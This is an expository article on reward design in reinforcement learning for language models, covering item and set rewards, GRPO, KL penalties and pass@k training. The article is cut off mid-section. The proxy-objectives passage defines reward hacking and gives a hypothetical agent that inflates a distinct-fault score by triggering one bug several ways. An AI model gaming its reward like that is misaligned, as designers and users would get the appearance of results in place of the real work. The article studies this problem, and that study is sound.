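# Set rewards, item rewards and proxy objectives in reinforcement learning

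## What a reward function scores and how an agent learns from it

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent produces an output (a move in a game, an answer to a maths question, a patch for a program), a reward function gives that output a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Since about 2022 this has also been a standard stage in building large language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a first phase in which the scores came from models of human preference, a second in which automatic checkers marked maths and code answers right or wrong, and a third, still under way, in which models use tools and act over many turns.

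Usually the reward is a number for one output, but a designer can also score several outputs together. For example, a coding assistant that proposes four fixes could earn a point for every fix that works, or a single point for the batch if any of the four works. These two rules can train quite different assistants. The difference matters whenever the worth of one output depends on the agent's other outputs.

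An item is one unit that a designer could score separately, and a set is several items considered together. An item reward scores one item without regard to the others. A set reward scores the whole set and cannot be written as an average of fixed scores for the items.

### The policy gradient

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing outputs, expressed as probabilities. For a language model, the policy gives each possible answer y to a prompt some probability π(y), and the model's parameters θ, its billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y. Training tries to raise the average reward:

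J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible answers y.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the main current training methods from this one expression, starting with the REINFORCE algorithm that Williams published in 1992. The obstacle is that nobody can list every possible answer. The trainer can only draw some answers from the model and score those. One identity from calculus gets around this: a small change in π(y) equals π(y) times the change in log π(y). Put that into the gradient of J, the direction in which the average reward climbs fastest, and it becomes an average over sampled answers:

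∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over answers drawn from the policy.

The gradient ∇log π(y) points in the direction that makes answer y more likely. The policy gradient method therefore samples an answer, scores it, and makes it more likely in proportion to its score.

In this raw form it is very noisy. Suppose every answer earns either 100 or 101. Each sampled answer, good or bad, then gets a push of about 100, and the one-point difference emerges only after a great many samples have cancelled out the rest. Subtracting a reference score b, called the baseline, from every reward reduces this noise. With b at 100.5, the pushes become +0.5 and −0.5, so the better answers become more likely from the start.

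Subtracting b does not change what the agent learns on average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the pushes ∇log π(y), averaged over the policy's own answers, sum to zero, and b times zero is still zero. The argument needs b to be independent of the particular answer it is subtracted from. Reward minus baseline is the advantage, A(y) = R(y) − b, and the final form of the rule is

∇J = the average of A(y) ∇log π(y).

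Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An answer that scores exactly the baseline does not change the policy. A reward of 0.6 can therefore make an answer more or less likely, depending on what reward the policy usually gets on that prompt.

A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. In the simplest methods, the advantage of the whole answer therefore multiplies the log-probability of every token in it, including the wasted ones.

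### GRPO with four answers

Proximal policy optimization, an older standard method, gets its baseline by training a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. It draws several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, and this stage of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

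Suppose the checker scores a group of four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. GRPO divides these by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, to get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers, with equal weight, and pushes down the probability of every token in the second and third.

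If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if each of G answers is right with probability p, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1−p)^G. With four answers, this happens in 12.5% of groups when the model solves the problem half the time, and in about 81% when it solves it 5% of the time. Using measured solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they put the figure at 44% for groups of eight.

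The group mean includes the score of the answer being judged, so it is not strictly independent of that answer. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this by using the mean score of the *other* answers. For the first answer above, the others scored 0, 0 and 1, so the baseline is 1/3 and the advantage is 2/3, compared with 1/2 under the plain group mean. The group-mean advantage is 3/4 of the leave-one-out advantage for all four answers, so the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the size of the learning step absorbs.

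Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong, and proposes using only reward minus group mean. By the formulas in Bay and Yearick, other things equal, a group with one right answer in four moves the parameters 87% as far as an evenly split group if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, and 75% as far if it doesn't. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing the extra weight weakens the signal from prompts where only one sample found the answer, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

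GRPO handles answers in groups, but it uses item rewards. The checker scores each answer separately, so the first answer earns its 1 whatever the other three contain. GRPO uses the group to estimate how well the policy usually does on this prompt, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. A set reward would score the four answers together, for example by giving 1 if at least one of them is right, so that a second correct answer adds nothing. The fraction of correct answers may look like a set reward, but it is just the average of the item rewards. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) note in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that averaging item rewards over a set leads back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

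### Three kinds of set

The literature applies set scores to collections that behave quite differently.

One kind of set consists of independent samples from one policy, such as the four answers above. The model writes each answer without seeing the others. Their order carries no information, and replacing one with a fresh sample doesn't change the others. Hamid and colleagues work with this kind of set, and *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

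Another kind of set is the parts of one output, such as the tokens, reasoning steps or factual claims in an answer, or the successive turns of an agent using tools. Later parts depend on earlier ones, so a trainer can't find out what step 3 contributed just by deleting it. The model has to write steps 4 onward again, because they would have come out differently without step 3. These outputs can also be very long. Zhang puts a reasoning answer at anywhere from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. To replay a single turn fairly, the trainer must also restore files, web pages and the rest of the agent's environment to the way they were.

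The last kind is the actions of several agents that share a task. Each agent may have its own policy and may respond to what the others do, so a change in one agent's behaviour changes the situation the others learn from. There is comparatively little work on this for language models. Four of the 56 core methods for tracing credit in Zhang's survey deal with several agents.

### Ten bug reports

The rest of this discussion uses the example of an agent that examines a program with five distinct faults and files ten bug reports. A report aimed at the one easy fault is valid with probability 0.95, and a report aimed at any of the four harder faults is valid with probability 0.5. The designer wants many distinct faults found, so a second valid report on the same fault adds no value.

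The agent samples the ten reports independently from one policy. It writes each report without knowledge of the others, so it cannot plan for one to take the easy fault and the next a hard one. Training can change only the probabilities that the agent aims a report at each of the five faults, while the 0.95 and the 0.5 stay fixed.

Such an agent might produce a batch of ten reports. Six concern the easy fault, and all six are valid. Two concern a second fault, and one of them is valid. One concerns a third fault and is valid, and the last concerns a fourth fault and is invalid. In total, eight of the ten reports are valid, and they cover three of the five faults.

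### Three decisions

A designer training this agent must make three separate choices, and much confusion about rewards comes from treating two of them as one.

The designer can score each report on its own, giving one point if it is valid, for a total of eight points across the batch. Alternatively, the designer can score the batch as a whole, giving one point for each distinct fault it reports, for a total of three.

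**How the score is shared out.** The policy gradient requires an advantage for every report, but a batch score is one number. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each item contributed to a score. The trainer may give all ten reports the same number, called a shared score. Each of the two failed reports then gets as much credit as the only report that found the third fault. Alternatively, the trainer may give each report its marginal contribution, which is the batch's score with that report minus the score without it.

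Hamid and colleagues tie this decision to the previous one, since their framework requires every sample in a set to receive the same learning signal. That requirement is a choice of method, because the same batch score could be divided among the samples in quite different ways.

Credit also has to be divided when there is only one output, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out for agents that act over many turns. A single score arrives at the end of the task, but the update applies to every token, so the training method has to set how much credit each action gets and how to spread it over that action's tokens. The choice of averaging can settle this unintentionally. If the trainer averages over all tokens at once, a longer action weighs more in the update than a shorter one with the same credit. The original GRPO formula instead divides each answer's contribution to the update by the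 answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. With an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and 0.001 for one of 1,000. The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* partly support this. When the researchers removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, but kept the same checker, a small model's wrong answers became substantially shorter.

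**What is measured in place of the goal.** Something has to decide that a report is valid and that two reports concern different faults. Perhaps a script accepts any report whose attached input crashes the program, and counts faults as distinct if their error messages differ. Three terms belong here:

- The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it.
- The proxy reward is the measurable score that training uses in its place.
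- Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective.

Definitions of reward hacking vary a little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts any gain in the measured score that comes from exploiting its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter formula that requires the true objective to get worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives a definition for code that researchers can test directly: a solution is a hack if it scores above one threshold on the tests used in training and below another on a fuller set of tests held back from training.

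In the bug-report example, an agent that learned to trigger one fault in five ways, each with a different error message, would get a batch score of five for a single fault. The score covers the whole set, as the designer intended, but it fails because the script counts each different error message as a separate fault. Conversely, a judge that assessed validity perfectly but scored each report separately would give the sample batch six points for the easy fault. All six reports would be true, but five would add no new information.

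## Scoring each item separately

When each output is scored separately, an agent can always maximize its average reward by producing one output over and over. This works because average reward, J = Σ π(y) R(y), is linear in the probabilities π(y), and its maximum is M, the highest reward that any single output earns.

- J = Σ π(y) R(y) ≤ M Σ π(y) = M, since no reward exceeds M and the probabilities sum to 1.
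- A policy that always produces an output with reward M has J = M, so no policy beats it.

The same policy is also best for a batch of ten independent outputs, which earns 10J on average.

Other policies can match this one if several outputs tie for the top score. Under a right-or-wrong checker, all correct answers tie, so any mixture of them is optimal. But the formula includes no reward for keeping the mixture, and training tends to narrow it. Suppose a model writes one correct solution with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1. The first is sampled three times as often, so training reinforces it three times as often and the gap widens. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe this self-reinforcing cycle in language models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*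 (2026) traces the narrowing to the average-reward objective itself.

### Bug reports scored one at a time

Suppose the bug-finding agent earns one point per valid report. If it aims all ten reports at the easy fault, it averages 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 valid reports, all of the same fault.

If the agent instead picks one of the five faults at random for each report, a report is valid with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59, so a batch of ten contains 5.9 valid reports on average. Each report has a 0.19 chance of being a valid report of the easy fault, so the agent finds that fault with probability 1 − 0.81^10, or about 0.88. It finds each harder fault with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. On average, it finds about 3.5 distinct faults.

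The designer wants distinct faults, but the item reward is higher for the first policy, at 9.5 against 5.9. Training also pushes the agent towards that policy. If the agent starts by aiming at each fault equally often, the baseline is 0.59, so a report on the easy fault has an average advantage of +0.36 and a report on a harder one has −0.09. The baseline rises as the agent shifts towards the easy fault, but it always lies between 0.5 and 0.95, so the average advantage stays positive for the easy fault and negative for the harder ones.

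The result would be fine if the ten reports concerned ten unrelated programs, because each valid report would then be worth as much as the last. Item rewards suit goals that add up in this way. They also make it easier to assign credit. In the sample batch described earlier, eight of the ten reports were valid. With the batch mean of 0.8 as the baseline, each valid report has an advantage of +0.2 and each failed one −0.8, so the two failed reports are penalized and get no credit for the other eight. Scoring ten reports takes only ten checks, which can run in parallel, whereas checking every pair for duplicates would take 45 comparisons.

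The agent gets this clear signal only for the outputs it samples. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive completions, such as those with swear words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model rarely produced such completions. A method that deliberately searched for low-scoring completions kept reducing the probability, with almost the same average reward. Standard training also fails to reinforce rare good outputs, for the same reason.

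### Penalizing departure from a reference policy

The usual remedy for narrowing is to charge the agent for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The trainer then maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets its price. To find the best policy, define

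π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this says R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective and the π_ref terms cancel, leaving

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

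An exponential is never zero, so every output that the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. However, a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. Suppose the reference policy in the bug-report example aims evenly at the five faults. The optimum then depends on β as follows:

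| Policy | Share of reports aimed at the easy fault | Valid reports | Distinct faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| β = 0.1 | 96% | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| β = 0.3 | 53% | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| β = 1 | 28% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Reference policy | 20% | 5.9 | 3.5 |

The penalty preserves variety only by holding the agent near a reference that is already varied. To find more than 3.5 faults, the agent would have to aim at the easy fault slightly less often than the reference does, and no value of β makes it do so. If the reference never aimed at the fifth fault, the penalized agent wouldn't either.

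The KL penalty for dropping outputs is also small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this form of KL divergence penalizes a model only where the model places probability, so the model can settle on one cluster of good outputs and drop the rest. If a policy drops outputs that hold half of the reference's probability and keeps the others in proportion, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets β to 0.01 with rewards of 0 or 1. With those settings, a gain of 0.007 in average reward is enough to offset the penalty.

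Under a right-or-wrong checker, the exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct solutions keep their relative shares. It also raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Real training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one and could not match the target distribution exactly. From all eight starting models, penalized training drove the share of valid outputs towards 1 and the variety of outputs towards zero, even though the same family contained policies much closer to the target.

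### Does training on item rewards lower pass@k?

For large language models, researchers usually test for narrowing with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changes pass@256, but lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it from 0.92 to 0.025.

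*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The maths tests covered Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. With the 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark, the base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses, since the researchers read its correct answers to the hardest AIME problems and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

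They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training. On held-out problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which the paper does not explain.

Zhang and Zhang, by contrast, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and found that the trained model beat the base model at every k they reported. They drew 32 answers to each of 1,506 problems from five maths benchmarks. The trained model scored 42.55% at k = 1 and 69.39% at k = 32, while the base model scored 19.24% and 62.68%.

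The range of k may account for much of the disagreement. The trained model's lead shrank by about 3.6 points with each doubling of k from 4 to 32. If that continued, the base model would catch up a little before k = 128, within the range where Yue's curves cross. That is only an extrapolation, but results that stop at k = 32 can't refute a claim about k in the hundreds. The same limitation applies to *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), where three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead up to k = 16.

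Results also depend on sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Yue's team used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, while Zhang and Zhang used 1.0 and 2,048. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the base model Qwen3-4B did not match its trained counterpart on AIME 2025 with 128 samples per question, but it did when the researchers pooled samples from several temperatures.

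*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) shows that token limits can create or hide a crossing, using DeepScaleR, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 8,000 tokens per answer, the base model hit the limit on 30.6% of answers and DeepScaleR on 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the margin was statistically reliable only at 32,000. A short limit doesn't always favour the trained model, since on programming problems, cutting the limit from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 put the trained models behind at every k tested.

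Yang also re-tested four of the trained models in Yue's study, with 1,000 problems and 128 samples each. All four curves crossed, but only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's crossing was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lack of significant results is weak evidence against a real decline, because tests of this size often miss small losses. In one comparison with twice as many samples, Yang estimated a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

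Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored reliably lower than their base models, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. The table shows each trained model's score minus its base model's score, in percentage points.

| Source | Base model | Test | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, held out | +18.1 | −5.2 (k = 256) |
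| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | +13.0 | −3.2 (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | +3.4 | −6.6 (k = 256) |
| Yang, DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,060 competition problems | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) |
| Yang, AceReason | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,060 competition problems | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) |
| Zhang and Zhang, GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Five maths benchmarks | +23.3 | +6.7 (k = 32) |

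The best-controlled evidence shows a small loss at large k. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four configurations and measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. All four models fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, and only one of the four crossings met the formal test. A model trained to imitate worked solutions finished 24 problems ahead of the base. The range of answers narrowed much more under GRPO. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, and the GRPO models gave about four.

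### Where the losses come from

A model that always gives the right answer to a problem scores 100% on it at every k, so collapse can lower pass@k only on problems where probability gathers on a wrong answer. For each of the two smaller models, Yang found 33 problems out of 1,060 that the base model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Without these problems the trained models score higher at k = 128, but Yang's selection method guarantees that result. The models' responses are more informative. A single repeated wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses to these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models could still solve. The trained models may have missed some of the 33 through bad luck, but in an earlier evaluation 13 of 22 such problems stayed unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

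Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overtraining. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

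Their tracking also showed that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. This complicates the claim that training teaches nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that ordinary training mainly reweights answers the model could already sample. Both can be true, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts could easily fail 256 times in a row.

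Forgetting could also reconcile the results. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning on hard problems can extend what a model solves but makes it forget easier ones. In heavily trained subjects the forgetting hides the gain, while on unfamiliar tasks there is little forgetting and pass@k can rise. Tool use can reverse the usual pattern. On the hardest tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored 33.5% at k = 1, against 36.3% for its base, then overtook it near k = 4 and led by 4 points at k = 64.

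## Rewarding the best of several attempts

A user who can try several answers may need only one of them to work. A trainer can target this case by using pass@k as the reward, instead of only measuring it after training. The trainer samples k answers to a problem and gives the group a reward of 1 if any answer is right and 0 if all are wrong.

### A test for set rewards

A score for a group may turn out to be an item reward written in a longer form. Hamid and colleagues give a formal test for this. Let f(y₁, …, yₙ) be the group's score, where the policy draws each answer independently. Then f is a set reward if no fixed function g of a single answer satisfies

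average of f(y₁, …, yₙ) = average of g(y), for every policy.

Here "fixed" means that g can't change as the policy changes during training.

The mean of the item rewards fails this test, because its average is just the average of R(y), so R itself serves as g.

The expected maximum reward over several attempts can't generally be written as the average of a fixed score g for each attempt. Suppose it could for two independent attempts at a problem with one right answer, worth 1, and one wrong answer, worth 0. A policy that is always wrong has an expected maximum of 0, so g(wrong) = 0. A policy that is always right has an expected maximum of 1, so g(right) = 1. A policy that is right half the time would then have an expected maximum of 0.5. But at least one of its two attempts is right with probability 0.75, so no such g exists. An average of fixed scores rises linearly with the probability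 of a right answer, while the expected maximum rises more slowly as that probability increases.

### Where the effort goes

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, differentiating the pass@k formula, 1 − (1−p)^k, gives

∇pass@k = k(1−p)^(k−1) ∇p,

where ∇p is the gradient that ordinary training follows when it scores each answer separately. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, read (1−p)^(k−1) as the probability that the other k−1 attempts all fail. One more success adds to the group's score only in that case.

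For k = 8, the factor is about 3.8 at p = 0.1 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. It equals 1 near p = 0.26, so pass@8 training puts more weight than ordinary training on problems with success rates below that value and less on problems above it.

The factor alone overstates the weight on the hardest problems, because the ordinary gradient also depends on p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this gradient is p(1−p) times the difference between the average push from right answers and the average push from wrong ones. The total weight on each problem is therefore the factor times p(1−p).

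| Success probability p | Factor for k = 8 | Ordinary weight | Pass@8 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.210 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 | 0.090 | 0.00000007 |

The pass@8 weight peaks at p = 1/9, so it shifts effort from problems that the model solves half the time to those it solves about one time in nine. A problem that the model never solves still gets no weight.

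On a single problem with right-or-wrong scores, pass@k training doesn't change which policy is best, since 1 − (1−p)^k rises whenever p does. In the bug-report example, if the agent gets one point when any of the ten reports is valid, its best policy is still to aim every report at the easy fault. If the agent starts by aiming evenly at the five faults, each report is valid with probability 0.59, and the factor for k = 10 is 10 × 0.41^9, or about 0.003. At first, the agent therefore moves towards the easy fault about 300 times more slowly than under item rewards. The reports stay varied mainly because the agent is hardly being trained. Rewarding distinct faults requires a different set reward.

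Pass@k does favour variety if the model can't tell in advance which approach a problem needs. Suppose that method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Ordinary training favours always using A, which solves 60% of problems whether the model gets one attempt or two. Choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 on each attempt raises pass@2 to 76%.

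Thrampoulidis and colleagues extend the calculation to other training methods. Suppose that a method multiplies the pushes from right and wrong answers by weights that depend only on the success rate. With enough samples per problem, it is then maximizing the average of some curve F(p) over the problems. They call F a surrogate reward. Some examples are:

- Ordinary training with a leave-one-out baseline has F(p) = p.
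- Pass@k training has F(p) = 1 − (1−p)^k.
- GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation, has F(p) = 2 arcsin(√p).

The slope of F shows how much weight training gives to problems at each success rate p. GRPO's slope is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 3.3 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and falls to 2 at p = 0.5. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy problems, as described earlier, whereas pass@k favours only the hard ones. Some trainers multiply GRPO's update by 1−p to concentrate on hard problems, which corresponds to the surrogate reward arcsin(√p) + √(p(1−p)).

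A trainer can get the effect of pass@k by reweighting ordinary right-or-wrong scores, without explicitly scoring groups. The equivalence is exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity, and it leaves out GRPO's usual limits on the size of each update.

### Estimating pass@k from a batch

The trainer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of answers. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, instead start from a standard unbiased estimate. If c of n answers are right, it is

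ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the fraction of all possible groups of k that contain at least one right answer. With eight answers, one of them right, and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups and 35 contain the right answer, so the estimate is 0.5. No unbiased estimate exists if n is smaller than k.

To train on this quantity, they convert it into a reward for each answer. The reward is k/n for a right answer and (k/n) × ρ(n−1, c, k−1) for a wrong one. With these rewards, the policy gradient estimate equals the pass@k gradient on average.

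In the example, the right answer receives a reward of 4/8 = 0.5, and each wrong answer receives 0.5 × ρ(7, 1, 3) = 0.5 × (1 − 20/35), or about 0.21. Counting groups gives the same numbers. Each answer belongs to 35 of the 70 groups, and its reward is the sum of those groups' scores divided by 70. All 35 groups that include the right answer score 1, so its reward is 35/70. Each wrong answer is in 15 of those groups, so its reward is 15/70.

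A positive reward makes an answer more likely only if it exceeds the baseline. Walder and Karkhanis say that the positive reward for wrong answers encourages exploration, but in this example each wrong answer's reward is about 0.04 below the average of 0.25, while the right answer's is 0.25 above it. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, compare the average score of groups containing an answer with the average score of groups formed without it. This gives the right answer an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer one of 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7.

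In *Set Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the exact gradient. For groups of n, the average advantage of a wrong answer is (1−p)^n − (1−p)^(n−1), which is never positive. Pass@k training therefore penalizes wrong answers less when the group is likely to contain a right answer anyway, rather than rewarding them for being different.

The gap between the two rewards shrinks as problems get easier. With one right answer in eight, the gap is 0.29, compared with 0.125 if k = 1. With four right answers, it is 0.014. With five or more, every group of four contains a right answer, so all eight answers earn 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

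The method also works for graded scores, such as the fraction of a program's tests that pass. It then maximizes max@k, the average of the highest score among k attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* includes a toy problem in which the best policy changes with k. The model draws a number from a bell curve with a fixed spread, and the reward is the number's square if it lies between 0 and 1, or zero otherwise. As k grows, the best centre for the curve moves closer to 1. A centre closer to 1 makes more attempts overshoot and earn nothing, but it also raises the chance that at least one lands just below 1. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives the same gradient estimate in another way, as a step towards training on answers that an older version of the model produced.

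### What training for pass@k changes

Walder and Karkhanis trained models with 16 answers per problem, subtracting a leave-one-out signal from the rewards to reduce noise. They trained and tested on separate parts of MATH for maths, and trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval for programming. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
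|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

In all four cases, pass@1 fell by 1.5 to 4 points and pass@16 rose by 5 to 11. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for making more random token choices, raised pass@16 much less. On MATH, Gemma's pass@16 reached only 44.0% with the best of the several bonus strengths the researchers tried.

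Differences of a point or so in these results may be noise. For any fixed model, each extra attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so going from two attempts to four can gain at most twice as much as going from one to two. Yet the Llama model trained with k = 1 gained 0.07 points on HumanEval from the second attempt and 1.77 from the next two. The gains at k = 16 are too large for such noise to explain.

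Pass@k and pass@1 rise together on any single problem, but the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that helps with one can hurt another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that pass@k training lowers pass@1 when it gives extra weight to problems whose updates hurt performance on others. For example, suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 45%, while average pass@8 rises from about 67% to 78%.

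Changing k during training can avoid this drawback. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. Its pass@k was higher than that of a model trained with k = 1 throughout, at every k above 1 that they tested, and its pass@1 was no lower. Training with k = 8 first keeps more kinds of solution in use, and switching to k = 1 then makes the successful ones more reliable.

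The rewards in those experiments give the right gradient on average, but they are never negative, which makes the gradient estimate noisier. Takashiro and colleagues subtracted a further baseline, which cut the variance of the gradient by an average of 77.4% when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Across five maths benchmarks, the baseline also raised average pass@256 by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

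### Rewarding what a procedure returns

Taking the best of k answers is one way to use several attempts. A trainer can also base the reward on another procedure, by running it on the group of attempts and scoring its output. The *Set Reinforcement Learning* note writes this reward as f(y₁, …, yₙ) = R(Alg(y₁, …, yₙ)), where Alg is the procedure that selects or produces the final answer.

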